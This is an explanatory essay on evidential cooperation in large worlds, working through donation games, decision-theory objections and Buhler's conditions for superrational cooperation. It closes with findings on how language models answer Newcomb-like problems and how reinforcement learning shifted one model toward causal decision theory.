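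ECL, unlike acausal trade, doesn't require you to model any individual partner, because your own decision serves as your prediction for everyone who decides as you do. But as CLR acknowledges, ECL requires a stronger assumption than acausal trade in one respect, which is that your decision is a guide to what agents with other goals will do, not just to what copies of you will do in a universe that mirrors yours.

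### The donation game

Oesterheld adapts Hofstadter's experiment into what he calls a donation game. Twenty people receive the same letter and each reply with C (cooperate) or D (defect). Sending C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, and sending D adds $5 to the sender's own. The players can't communicate, and each cares only about their own money. They know that the organizer picked them because they think alike about such puzzles.

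You earn $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. If everyone defects, each player gets $5, but if everyone cooperates, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. A lone defector gets $43 and a lone cooperator gets nothing.

Let *a* be the probability that any other player cooperates if you do, and *b* the probability that they cooperate if you defect. You then expect 38*a* dollars from cooperating and 5 + 38*b* dollars from defecting, so cooperating is better when *a* − *b* is greater than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. Only the difference between the two probabilities matters, so cooperating is better if *b* is 10 per cent and *a* is 25 per cent, but defecting is better if the others are 95 per cent likely to cooperate whatever you do.

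With more players, a smaller difference is enough. In a game with *n* players, cooperating is the better choice when *a* − *b* is greater than 5/(2(*n* − 1)). For a thousand players, this threshold is about a quarter of a percentage point. With only three players, even exact copies should defect, because the other two can give you at most $4 between them.

The players also have to be ignorant of one another's choices. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has handled these replies for years and can predict them almost perfectly. As you hand over your card, he tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your choice now gives you almost no further evidence about theirs, so you defect, which gets you $7 instead of $2. He tells every player his predictions, so they all reason this way and nearly all defect. Learning that all the others had cooperated would also give you a reason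 to defect, since you would get $43 instead of $38. An updateless agent would still cooperate, because it follows the policy it would have chosen before hearing the prediction.

Some experiments on people fit this pattern. In studies of the prisoner's dilemma that Oesterheld cites, 97 per cent of participants defected when they knew that the other player had defected, and 84 per cent when they knew that the other had cooperated. When they didn't know, only 63 per cent defected. People would behave this way if some of them treated their own choice as evidence about the other player's, though the standard explanation is that they were being irrational.

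### What your choice is evidence of

Players in the donation game know that they think alike, but in most situations you have to judge whose choices yours is evidence about. Oesterheld points out that if you do something for only one reason, your choice tells you nothing about people who don't know or care about that reason. If you cooperate only because you accept the argument for ECL, and the other nineteen players all dismiss it, your choice is no evidence that they will cooperate.

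A common objection is that treating your choices as evidence leads to foolish decisions in other cases. In an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a study finds that 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before 50, compared with 10 per cent of people who don't. A second study finds that a gene causes both the abscesses and gum chewing. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing gum therefore protects both groups, but deciding to chew it seems to be bad news, because it suggests that you have the gene.

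Oesterheld gives two replies. The first is that some decision theories ignore correlations that come from a common cause, such as a gene, but count those that come from similar ways of deciding. An agent following one of these theories would chew the gum and still cooperate in the donation game. The second is that even evidential decision theory (EDT) may recommend chewing. The gene presumably works by making people want gum, so if you read the studies and then decide by calculation, your decision is only weak evidence about your genes. Similarly, a wet lawn is only weak evidence of rain if you know the sprinkler was on.

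### How much correlation is enough

Now suppose that only two agents are involved, and each can either give the other a benefit *B* or keep a smaller amount *K* for itself. Let P(C|C) be the probability that the other agent cooperates if you do, and P(C|D) the probability that it cooperates if you defect. If you cooperate, you expect P(C|C) × *B*. If you defect, you expect P(C|D) × *B* + *K*. Cooperating is therefore better when

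*B* > *K* / (P(C|C) − P(C|D)).

For exact copies, the difference between the probabilities is 1, so any benefit greater than *K*, the amount you give up, is enough. If the other agent makes the same choice as you 80 per cent of the time, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the benefit has to be more than *K*/0.6, or five thirds of *K*. At 55 per cent, it has to be more than ten times *K*.

CLR writes that ECL makes it impossible for one side to cooperate while the other defects, which is true only if their decisions are perfectly correlated. If their decisions match 80 per cent of the time, a cooperator gets nothing one time in five, but it still cooperates because its average payoff is higher than if it defected.

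Oesterheld also considers many perfectly correlated agents who each choose between serving their own goal and helping a randomly chosen agent. Suppose a thousand agents can each produce either 10 units for themselves or 11 for someone else. If they all help, each receives help once on average and expects 11 units instead of 10. The size of the group doesn't matter, because a larger group has more helpers but each is less likely to pick any given agent. On these assumptions, each agent should serve whichever goal it can serve best, even if that goal isn't its own. About 37 per cent of the agents would receive no help, but the luck evens out if each goal has many supporters, because a paperclip made anywhere counts for everyone who wants paperclips. Oesterheld calls the perfect symmetry of this example unrealistic.

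You gain less from cooperating when some of the agents who decide like you also share your values. Treutlein shows that when there are very many agents, what you do in your own universe has a negligible effect on how well your goal fares overall. Nearly all the loss from cooperating comes from the other agents who share your values and make the same sacrifice. Suppose every agent you correlate with wants either paperclips or thumbtacks, and each can give up 10 of its own product to make 20 of the other. If you want paperclips and a fraction *q* of these agents want thumbtacks, then when they all cooperate you gain 20*q* paperclips per agent and lose 10(1 − *q*). You come out ahead only if *q* is greater than one third.

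If all the agents you correlate with share your values, you have nothing to gain from ECL. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that agents may well be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

Agents can choose smaller favours when few of the others have different values, but the gains shrink quickly. In one of Treutlein's models, two kinds of agent have equal resources, and each goal benefits in proportion to the square root of what an agent spends on it. The first resources spent on a neglected goal therefore achieve the most, which is why the two kinds can gain by helping each other. Suppose each kind believes that a fraction *q* of the other agents have the other goal. This can be less than half for both kinds, because each may treat its own existence as evidence that its values are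 common. If every agent gives a share *s* of its resources to the other goal, each kind expects its own goal to receive, per agent, a benefit proportional to

(1 − *q*)√(1 − *s*) + *q*√*s*.

The expected benefit is greatest when *s* = *q*²/(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²). It is then √(*q*² + (1 − *q*)²), compared with 1 − *q* if nobody helps.

| Fraction with the other goal | Share of resources given away | Gain from cooperating |
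|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 41% |
| 1/4 | 10% | 5% |
| 1/10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

When *q* is small, halving it cuts the gain to roughly a quarter, because half as many agents help you and each gives less. Treutlein finds that the gains shrink more slowly if returns are logarithmic, since extra resources for a well-funded goal are then worth even less. He also argues that *q* can account for doubts about whether other agents are similar enough to you. So the table also shows how little you gain if few of the agents that decide like you have the other goal.

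### Weak correlations with very many agents

Your correlation with most distant agents would be much weaker than 80 per cent. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 per cent of agents make decisions about whether to cooperate that don't correlate with yours at all. If the remaining agents number a billion, and your cooperating makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, you can expect 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 = 10 million more cooperators.

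He adds that it doesn't matter if many free riders also benefit from your help. He is clearly right about the donation game, where you could add 10,000 players who always defect and cooperators would still earn as much from one another as before. But if each favour can serve only one goal, a favour to a goal that no cooperator shares is wasted.

Multiplying a small probability by a huge number may look like Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always promise enough to make paying worthwhile on average. Most people conclude that the reasoning is flawed.

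Oesterheld replies that ECL almost certainly gets you something, unlike a mugging, where you have only a tiny chance of getting anything. He compares ECL to a box of a million balls, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of being blue. Any ball you draw is unlikely to be blue, but you can be confident that the box contains quite a few blue ones. If each of the billion agents independently had a 1 per cent chance of switching to cooperation with you, the number who switched would almost certainly be within 10,000 of 10 million.

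Oesterheld's reply assumes that whether one agent follows your choice is independent of whether the others do. Suppose instead there is a 1 per cent chance that all billion agents follow your choice and a 99 per cent chance that none do. On average, 10 million still follow it, but you would most likely help for nothing. Some of the uncertainty about ECL is of this kind. If CDT is correct, it is correct for everyone, so having more agents doesn't make ECL more likely to work. The reply therefore addresses the worry that each correlation is weak, but not doubts about the theory behind all of them. Even so, someone who thinks there is a one in five chance that choices should count as evidence is not relying on a tiny probability.

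An Effective Altruism Forum comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* suggests that correlation can make other long shots look less like Pascal's muggings. One vote rarely decides an election, but if correlated agents on countless worlds all decide to vote, some of them will probably make a large difference. The commenter cautions that such agents may also share biases, so their efforts could all fail for the same reason.

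### Helping agents who can't return the favour

In ordinary cooperation, you usually help those who can help you back. ECL doesn't require this, as Oesterheld shows with a game he calls the donation ladder. The players are on a long list but don't know their positions. Each can give $5 to the next player down or keep $2. The first player can't receive anything from the others, and the last has nobody to give to. Even if they played many rounds, no player could reward the one who helped them.

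You can still expect to gain by cooperating, because the player above you faces the same choice and thinks as you do. If you cooperate, that player probably does too, and you get $5, whereas if you defect, you probably get only your own $2. On a long list, cooperating is worth it if it raises the probability that the player above you cooperates by more than 40 percentage points, because the $2 you give up is 40 per cent of the $5 you could get.

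According to CLR, you should therefore choose whom to help based on which goal you can benefit most, not on who might help you, and expect the agents best placed to serve your own goal to do the same.

Correlated decisions give stronger civilizations a reason to help weaker ones. In one of Oesterheld's examples, you lead a civilization that encounters a far more primitive one, and your advisers recommend destroying it and taking its resources. The primitive civilization could never retaliate or repay you. But civilizations in this universe hide their strength, so you don't know how yours ranks. If you spare the weaker civilization, you have more reason to expect that a stronger one would spare yours.

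The weaker side may not know that the stronger one exists. Oesterheld imagines universes with laws so simple that their inhabitants see no reason to believe in any others, so they cooperate only among themselves. Inhabitants of more complicated universes, who do believe in others, should still help them, because someone else may know about the helpers' own values and be able to serve them, although the helpers will never discover who that is.

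Cooperation on the ladder can break down if the players know their positions. The first player has nobody above them, so they defect, which earns them $2, while cooperating would earn them nothing. The second player foresees this and realizes they will get no help whatever they do, so they defect too. The same reasoning applies to each player down the list, so everyone ends up with $2. If all the players on a list of 100 had cooperated, the first would have got nothing and the other 99 would have got $5 each, for an average of $4.95.

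The same effect occurs in the prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. Players have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the start. On the ladder, updateless players would all cooperate, including the first, because they would have chosen that policy before learning their positions. Oesterheld suggests that players who aren't updateless and are far down the ladder might do better not to think the problem through. Player 42 defects only because they foresee how the 41 players above them will act. If they noticed only that player 41 was in almost the same position, they would cooperate, and player 41 probably would too. But it is hard to see how anyone who already understood the problem could follow this advice.

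Powerful civilizations may face the same difficulty. If every civilization advertised its strength, the strongest would learn that no other was stronger and would lose this reason to be kind. Oesterheld suggests that uncertainty about rank may be one reason for civilizations to stay hidden.

### Why pretending gains nothing

Much ordinary cooperation works because people reward the good behaviour they see, which also gives people a reason to seem more cooperative than they are. Oesterheld gives the example of governments that heavily publicize international agreements that achieve little. Distant civilizations can't see you, so seeming cooperative doesn't help, and your gain depends on how your actual choice correlates with theirs.

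If you tell everyone that you will cooperate in the donation game and then secretly defect, you should expect players who think like you to do the same, which leaves each of you with $5 instead of $38. Changing your mind at the last moment doesn't help either, since the others are likely to do the same. Likewise, if you use half of what you set aside for distant goals on looking generous or worrying about cheats, you should expect similar agents to waste half of theirs.

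You also can't gain by writing an exception for yourself into the rule. Oesterheld imagines a player named Dennis who decides that the rational policy is to cooperate unless your name is Dennis. The other players have no reason to care about Dennis's name, so a player named Dana who reasons as he does will exempt Dana instead. In effect, Dennis is following the policy "exempt yourself", and if everyone follows it, everyone defects.

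Correlation deters cheating only if it is strong enough. If each of the other nineteen players is just 5 percentage points more likely to cooperate when you do, cooperating brings you an average of only 0.05 × $38 = $1.90 from them, so you do better by defecting. An agent whose choice doesn't correlate with anyone else's can defect without losing any of what the others give it.

### If the world is infinite

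All these calculations assume a finite number of agents. In a world that already contains infinite good and infinite bad, no act seems to change the totals, and the balance between them may be undefined. Suppose every good life is worth 1 and every bad life is worth −1. If you count them alternately, starting with a good one, the running total keeps switching between 1 and 0. But if you count the same lives in a different order, with two good lives for each bad one, the total grows without limit.

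CLR calls this problem infinitarian paralysis and concedes that it may be a strong argument against ECL. CLR replies that other ethical theories face the same problem, but this overlooks that in ordinary cases you can compare two outcomes by looking only at the places where they differ. If you save a drowning child, the rest of the infinite world stays as it was, and the difference is one life. This comparison doesn't work for ECL, because your choice is evidence about infinitely many agents. If they all cooperate, infinitely many civilizations that want paperclips each give up 10 of them, and infinitely many that want thumbtacks each make 20 paperclips. For an agent that wants paperclips, the difference is an infinite gain minus an infinite loss, which is undefined, like the original total.

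ECL may have an advantage over ordinary ethics in another respect. Oesterheld considers it a form of what Nick Bostrom calls class action, in which your choice correlates with an infinite amount of value even though each agent's act has only finite effects. He isn't sure whether this makes the problem harder or helps solve it.

It might help to measure the average value per civilization inside a growing sphere around Earth, instead of the total value. If only you do something worth 100 units, its contribution to the average shrinks towards zero as the sphere grows. But if one civilization in a million decides as you do, and each does something worth 100 units, the average rises by 0.0001 units however large the sphere becomes. The paperclip example also has a definite answer on this measure, because the answer depends only on the fraction of civilizations that want thumbtacks.

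Measuring averages has its own problems. Separate universes may have no common space in which to draw a sphere, and a different order of counting can give a different average. Averaging also implies that saving everyone on Earth would have no value unless enough other civilizations did something similar, which few people would accept. Oesterheld doesn't commit to any solution, but he expects whichever one succeeds to preserve most of the conclusions people have drawn for finite worlds.

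## Whether agents with different values decide alike

ECL gives you a reason to help distant agents only if your choice is evidence about what agents with other values will do, and only if such evidence is a reason to act. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) deny that such evidence is ever a reason to act, however similar the agents are.

### Good news that changes nothing

Defenders of causal decision theory (CDT) rely largely on medical examples, such as the chewing-gum problem, which Oesterheld groups with an older one called the Smoking Lesion. In the older example, a genetic lesion causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would be evidence that you don't have the lesion, but it wouldn't remove the lesion, so you would lose the pleasure for nothing. Followers of CDT think anyone who makes sacrifices for distant civilizations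 is making the same mistake, because the sacrifice is evidence of a good outcome but does nothing to bring it about.

Defenders of evidential decision theory (EDT) answer with the tickle defence, which generalizes the earlier point about wanting gum. Once you notice the craving through which the gene works, acting on it gives you no further evidence about your genes.

In the chewing-gum example, suppose that 90 per cent of people who crave gum have the gene, whether or not they chew. Someone with the craving then has a 0.9 × 89 + 0.1 × 8 = 80.9 per cent chance of dying early if they chew, and a 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 11 = 90.2 per cent chance if they don't. If 5 per cent of people without the craving have the gene, their chances are about 12 per cent with gum and 15 per cent without. In both groups, people who chew are less likely to die early, so chewing is the better choice under both EDT and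 CDT.

The tickle defence may also undermine ECL, because self-knowledge can remove the correlations that ECL needs. Suppose two copies of a program each cooperate with the same probability but draw their random numbers independently. If you are one copy and know that the probability is one half, your cooperating is no evidence about what the other copy will do. If you know only that the probability is either 0.9 or 0.1, with both equally likely, the other copy has an 82 per cent chance of cooperating if you do and an 18 per cent chance if you don't. Your choice is evidence about the other copy only because it is evidence about an inclination that you share and don't yet know.

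An evidentialist therefore has to claim that people can detect a craving before they choose but can't detect the outcome of their own reasoning. This is plausible for someone still working through a problem, since they can't know the result of a calculation until they have done it. It is less plausible for someone who settled their view of ECL years ago and already knows what they will do. That person could still treat their original reasoning as the real choice, which is close to what an updateless agent does.

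Decision theories that ignore correlations from a common cause, such as a gene, don't need the tickle defence. Oesterheld's examples include Wolfgang Spohn's revision of CDT and Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory (FDT).

ECL may have fewer partners under theories such as FDT than under EDT. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* explains that EDT needs only evidence that two agents will choose alike, while FDT needs a logical connection between their choices. Two civilizations might tend to choose alike because similar evolutionary pressures gave both a cooperative temperament. That resemblance can count under EDT, subject to the tickle defence, but not under FDT.

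These arguments haven't convinced philosophers. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 39 per cent of professional philosophers took both boxes in Newcomb's problem, according to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a 2026 LessWrong post about how language models answer such puzzles. This was the most common answer, up from about 30 per cent in the survey published in 2014. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that one-boxers changed their minds, because nearly half the respondents to the earlier survey had given neither answer. Larger polls split almost evenly, with one-boxing slightly ahead, according to the same post.

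### Betting on evidential decision theory

Someone unsure which decision theory is right could compare how much is at stake under each. The same post quotes a comment by Tomasik that does this for Newcomb's problem. If the one-boxers are right, choosing correctly gains you about $999,000, but if the two-boxers are right, it gains you only $1,000, so a person in doubt should lean towards one box. Tomasik adds that doubt would seem to favour taking both boxes if the opaque box held at most $1,001.

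In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), William MacAskill and four co-authors, including Oesterheld and Treutlein, used this kind of reasoning to argue that an altruist should often act on EDT even if CDT seems much more likely to be correct. Their reason was that a large world raises the stakes under EDT and leaves them unchanged under CDT.

Suppose the boxes hold doses of medicine that each save one life. The transparent box holds 10 doses, the opaque box holds 11 or none, and the predictor is right 99 times in 100. According to EDT, taking only the opaque box saves 0.99 × 11 = 10.89 lives on average, and taking both saves 10 + 0.01 × 11 = 10.11, so one box is better by 0.78 lives. According to CDT, taking both is better by 10 lives. If you weight these differences by your confidence in each theory, taking one box is better only if you are more than about 93 per cent confident in EDT.

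Now suppose that 10,000 agents in a large world, including you, face this choice and will all choose alike. Under EDT, taking one box is better by 7,800 lives, because your doing so is evidence that they all do. Under CDT, taking both is still better by only 10 lives, because you affect only your own boxes. You should now take one box if your confidence in EDT is above about 0.13 per cent.

The argument depends on altruism. If you cared only about your own supply of medicine, the other 9,999 agents' boxes would be irrelevant, and the stakes under EDT would stay at 0.78 doses. The argument also depends on weighing the theories by what is at stake under each. Some philosophers hold that you should instead follow whichever theory you consider most likely, and on that view someone who is 60 per cent sure of CDT takes both boxes.

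Weighing the theories also requires a common scale, which means deciding how much a life saved under EDT counts relative to one saved under CDT. This seems easier than comparing value across rival moral theories, because CDT and EDT agree about every choice that is evidence only of its own effects. It is therefore natural to give a life the same value in both.

A harder objection is that the wager sets no lower limit on how probable EDT must be. With enough correlated agents, even a one-in-a-billion chance that EDT is correct would decide what you do. Some people will see this as a reason to cooperate, and others as a sign that the method is flawed. If the number of agents is infinite, the stakes may be undefined.

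Even if the wager succeeds, it shows only that you should do what EDT recommends. EDT might recommend keeping your resources for your own goal, depending on which agents your choice is evidence about.

### The near-copies objection

Your decisions may correlate only with those of very close copies of yourself. Those copies would mostly share your values, so you would gain nothing from ECL.

Oesterheld is sceptical of this objection, though he concedes that there is no agreed theory of how such correlations work. He argues that decision theories, as currently conceived, are compatible with a huge range of minds. An agent that follows EDT can estimate probabilities by many methods and can want anything. The paperclip and thumbtack machines could run the same decision procedure with different goals, and that procedure could lead both to cooperate.

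This reply shows that agents can share your decision procedure without sharing your values. But ECL also requires your choice to be strong enough evidence about what those agents will do, compared with what it tells you about agents who share your values. Suppose you want paperclips, and equal numbers of distant agents want paperclips and thumbtacks. Each cooperator gives up 10 of its own product to make 20 of the other. If your cooperating makes each thumbtack agent 2 percentage points more likely to cooperate, you can expect 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 extra paperclips from each of them. If it also makes each paperclip agent 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate, you can expect 0.1 × 10 = 1 fewer paperclip from each of those.

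Cooperating is then evidence that there will be fewer paperclips, and the expected loss grows with the size of the world. To break even, your correlation with the thumbtack agents has to be at least half as strong as your correlation with the paperclip agents. DiGiovanni finds such an imbalance plausible and concludes that ECL may give no practical guidance to humans or early AIs, and probably gives none to advanced superintelligences.

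Values may affect whether agents decide alike, because whether cooperation benefits you depends on how common your goal is, how easily others can serve it and how much you care about distant places. An agent whose goal is rare may follow the same procedure as you, put in its own figures and correctly defect. This is compatible with Oesterheld's reply, but your cooperation is then weaker evidence about that agent than about one whose figures resemble yours.

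Accepting superrationality isn't enough to make two agents' choices correlate either. The agents also need to share the step in their reasoning that determines whether they cooperate. Suppose you cooperate because you have estimated how many civilizations want other things and found that the gains exceed what you give up. A distant agent also accepts superrationality, but it defects because it thinks that infinite worlds make all such estimates meaningless. Another cooperates without any estimate because it follows a general rule of being kind to strangers. If your estimate had come out the other way, you would have defected, but their choices would have been the same.

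### Buhler's conditions

Buhler's *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* tries to specify what has to match. Two agents are "decision-entangled" if their choices in a particular game depend on each other, so that one could not have chosen differently without the other doing so too. For Alice to cooperate with Bob on superrational grounds, she needs enough confidence in each of the following:

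- She and Bob have compatible decision theories, meaning that both theories allow for superrationality or neither does.
- In their situation, they would form similar beliefs from similar evidence, and neither can alter this on their own.
- They have seen compatible evidence.
- Superrationality is correct, so entanglement is a reason to act.

Agents can share a decision theory and still decide differently. In one of Buhler's examples, John and Arif both follow EDT, but John believes their decisions are entangled and Arif does not, so John cooperates and Arif defects. Arif is right that their decisions are not entangled, because their ways of forming beliefs, or the evidence they had, led them to different conclusions.

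How confident Alice must be depends on the payoffs. Buhler's *Appendix* works this out for the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, in which both players get $3 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets $5. Let *t* be her confidence that they are entangled and *g* the probability that Bob cooperates if they aren't. Cooperating is better for her when

*t* > (1 + *g*)/(3 + *g*).

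This threshold ranges from one third, if an unconnected Bob would certainly defect, to one half, if he would certainly cooperate. When *g* is one half, the threshold is three sevenths. Bob then makes the same choice as Alice with probability 3/7 + ½ × 4/7 = 5/7, the 71 per cent that EDT required for an imperfect copy.

The threshold depends on *g* because a lone defector gets $5, so cooperating costs Alice $2 if Bob cooperates and $1 if he defects. If a lone defector got $4 instead, cooperating would cost her $1 either way. The threshold would then be one third whatever the value of *g*, and she wouldn't need to guess what Bob would do if his decision were unconnected to hers.

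The first three conditions concern entanglement, and modest doubts about each add up. If Alice is 70 per cent confident of each and treats them as independent, she is only 34 per cent confident that all three hold. That is barely enough to justify cooperating, even if Bob would always defect when his decision is not connected to hers. These doubts matter less in a large world, because the conditions can fail for most agents as long as they hold for enough of those with other values.

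One commenter thought the conditions about how beliefs form were unnecessary. Suppose Alice and Bob reach the same beliefs by completely different routes, and these beliefs include that they share all their beliefs and a decision procedure. If that procedure is EDT, both will cooperate. Buhler replied with a case in which Bob cooperates no matter what. Alice may believe that their decisions are entangled, and they may both cooperate, but if she defected, Bob would still cooperate and she would earn $5 instead of $3.

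The commenter is right about what Alice should do given her beliefs, but Buhler is right that those beliefs may be false. This matters for ECL because nobody can check beliefs about distant agents against what those agents do, so a civilization could cooperate indefinitely because it believes in a correlation that doesn't exist.

### Knowing too much

Even a strong correlation can disappear when agents learn more. Oesterheld, adapting a remark by Paul Almond, writes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power". In the donation game, once the postal worker reported that nearly everyone else would defect, no player had a reason to cooperate.

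Players who aren't updateless can protect themselves by committing in advance. If they had all committed to cooperating no matter what they heard at the post office, the postal worker couldn't have made his pessimistic forecast come true by repeating it.

The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* observes that learning about a distant partner seems to help acausal trade but harm ECL, and suggests that the two may depend on learning different kinds of things. Knowing what a distant agent wants is useful in both cases, since you can't serve a goal you know nothing about. Knowing what the agent will choose lets a trader check that its partner is keeping to the deal, but under ECL it means that your own choice gives you no further evidence about the agent's.

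Powerful civilizations may be the worst affected. A superintelligence might work out from physics and biology roughly what fraction of civilizations cooperate, which would put it in the same position as a player who has spoken to the postal worker. Unless it is updateless, it may therefore have the least reason to help others, even though it could help them the most.

### Why "everyone should help me" does not generalize

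If your choice is evidence about what others will do, you may be tempted to choose something that would suit you very well if everyone did it. Dennis's exemption for himself failed because others would use the same form of reasoning to exempt themselves.

People routinely judge which features of one person's choice carry over to others. In Oesterheld's example, Anna injures her right arm, bandages it with her left hand and calls a doctor. When Bob later injures his left arm, we expect him to treat his own injury because we understand why Anna treated hers. We don't expect him to bandage his right arm, or Anna to bandage hers again. Oesterheld compares this problem to identifying the principle behind an action when applying Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that you should act only on principles you could want everyone to follow. He knows of no general method for solving either problem,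 but thinks the question about correlations at least has a correct answer.

A paperclip machine that makes thumbtacks because of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) should expect similar agents elsewhere to help with goals other than their own, including making paperclips, where this takes few resources. It shouldn't expect them all to make thumbtacks.

### Negative correlations

A stranger possibility is that your cooperating makes it less likely that some other agents cooperate, but Oesterheld doubts that this is common. Suppose you think that 0.1 per cent of the agents who have considered ECL cooperate, and then you learn that one of them, picked at random, does. You would raise your estimate slightly. If agents' choices were negatively correlated, you would have to lower it. A few agents may reason as you do and then do the opposite, but he sees no reason for evolution to produce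 many of them.

He also argues mathematically that three agents can all decide alike but can't all decide oppositely. If Alice always does the opposite of Bob, and Bob always does the opposite of Carol, then Alice and Carol always do the same thing. For *n* agents, he uses covariance to measure how the choices of each pair vary together, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Because the variance of the number of cooperators can't be negative, the average covariance between two agents can't fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)), although it can be as high as 1/4.

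Suppose there are 1,000 agents, each equally likely to cooperate or defect. Learning that an average agent cooperates rather than defects can raise the expected number of other cooperators by up to 999 but can lower it by at most one. If you don't know whether your decision correlates positively or negatively with the others', you might therefore act as if the correlation were positive, since your choice would hardly matter otherwise. Oesterheld is unsure whether this last step works, because it depends on how likely you think each pattern of correlations is.

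The limit on the total also supports ECL less than it seems to, because it allows negative correlations between groups with different values. Suppose 500 of the agents want paperclips and always choose alike, while the other 500 want thumbtacks and always do the opposite. If you want paperclips and cooperate, 499 others cooperate with you and 500 defect. That total of 499 is only one lower than if you had defected, which is within the limit, but the agents who could have returned your help, those who want thumbtacks, have all defected. The case against such correlations therefore has to rest on how minds are likely to develop rather than on mathematics.

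An agent would not gain by making itself negatively correlated with others so that its own defection would be evidence that they cooperate. It would have to find out what the others were doing and then do the opposite, so it would cooperate whenever they defected. An agent whose choice correlates with nobody's has no need for this plan, because it can simply defect. If its choice does correlate with the others', its decision to rewrite itself is evidence that they are rewriting themselves too, which is bad news. Oesterheld compares the plan to committing yourself to output the hundredth digit of π, and then outputting 6 in the hope of making that digit a 6.

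### Human choices as evidence about AI choices

Some of the most powerful agents in a large world may be AIs whose goals differ from those of the species that built them. Finnveden's *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* takes ECL to recommend benefiting the values of those whose decisions might correlate with ours. Whether this includes AIs depends on a question that Finnveden used as the title of another post in 2023, *Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?*

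Buhler's conditions give some grounds for thinking that agents with different values could decide alike. An AI trained on its makers' writing has encountered the same arguments about decision theory as they have. If a human cooperates because a certain argument is sound, and an AI would judge that argument the same way, the human's choice is evidence about the AI's. The AI's different goal needn't prevent this. Distant AIs would have learned from other species' writing, but the arguments in it might well be similar, since decision theory doesn't depend on human biology.

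But an AI's reasoning may depend more on the rewards it received in training than on the arguments it has read. If an AI learned to defect because defecting earned it higher scores, a human who is persuaded by the case for ECL can infer little from their own decision about what that AI will do.

Timing also creates an asymmetry, because the makers choose before their AI does. They can't know what it will choose, but it may be able to look up what they chose. It may also know enough to predict what makers on other worlds typically do. Its choice then gives it little or no evidence about how any makers behave, so unless it is updateless, it has no evidential reason to help them. If the makers foresee this, their generosity gives them no reason to expect help from AIs. This resembles the donation ladder, where cooperation could unravel once the players knew their positions.

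### What language models answer

Language models provide some evidence about how AIs reason about these problems. In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision gives information about a prediction or about similar agents. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, their main result was that models were more likely to take one box if they understood decision theory better or were more capable in general.

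DTBench is the benchmark based on this work. It has 407 questions that test understanding and 130 that ask for the model's own view, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The first kind, such as questions about what EDT recommends in a given case, have correct answers, and random guessing gets 40 per cent of them right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was getting 98 per cent right by August 2026. That score excludes the questions about the model's own view, which have no correct answers.

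*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, an informal test from June 2025, found the same preference for one box in every model it tested. Pilot results suggested that cooperating with a copy was less popular, even though the two problems have a similar structure. If so, the models may have been responding to a famous puzzle rather than applying a principle. A commenter noted that some answers used language typical of LessWrong, such as calling the predictor Omega, which suggests that the models had picked up that community's views in training.

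*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* repeated the exercise in early 2026 with seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3. All seven took one box. When the opaque box held at most $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. DeepSeek and Grok had calculated that taking one box would yield about $990 on average and taking both about $1,010, but Grok still took one. In the Smoking Lesion, every model that gave an answer chose to smoke. The combination of taking one box and smoking fits FDT, or EDT with the tickle defence. The post's author cautions that this was only an exploration and that the wording of the prompts may have influenced the answers.

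It is also hard to distinguish these theories using the benchmark. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on that model, describes a nearly straight-line relationship between how well models understood decision theory and how often they gave the answer that EDT recommends. Contributors to the benchmark replied in the comments that EDT and FDT agree on almost all the questions, so the trend could equally be towards FDT. They also listed 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT, excluding questions that also test something else. EDT and FDT give the same answer on 13 of them, so the model didn't fully agree with either theory there. One was a disguised version of the Smoking Lesion, and Opus 4.7 gave the answer equivalent to not smoking.

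Training can also change these views. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) reports an experiment that used reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In various stories, the model had to decide whether to give up one point so that a copy of itself would get two. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt, scored each by how its choice would do on average against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

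This method rewards defection even though the players are copies. Suppose eight of the answers cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator meets seven other cooperators and eight defectors, for an average of (7 × 1 − 8 × 1)/15, or about −0.07 points. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven other defectors, for an average of (8 × 2)/15, or about 1.07 points. Training therefore makes cooperation rarer, although 16 cooperators would have earned 1 point each and 16 defectors would have earned nothing.

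After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory when asked directly. On the DTBench questions about its own views, 24 answers moved from EDT to CDT and two moved the other way. Before training, it never agreed in 20 attempts that cooperating with a copy was irrational, and afterwards it agreed in 18. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in this game, it always answered no, both before and after training. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in all 100 answers.

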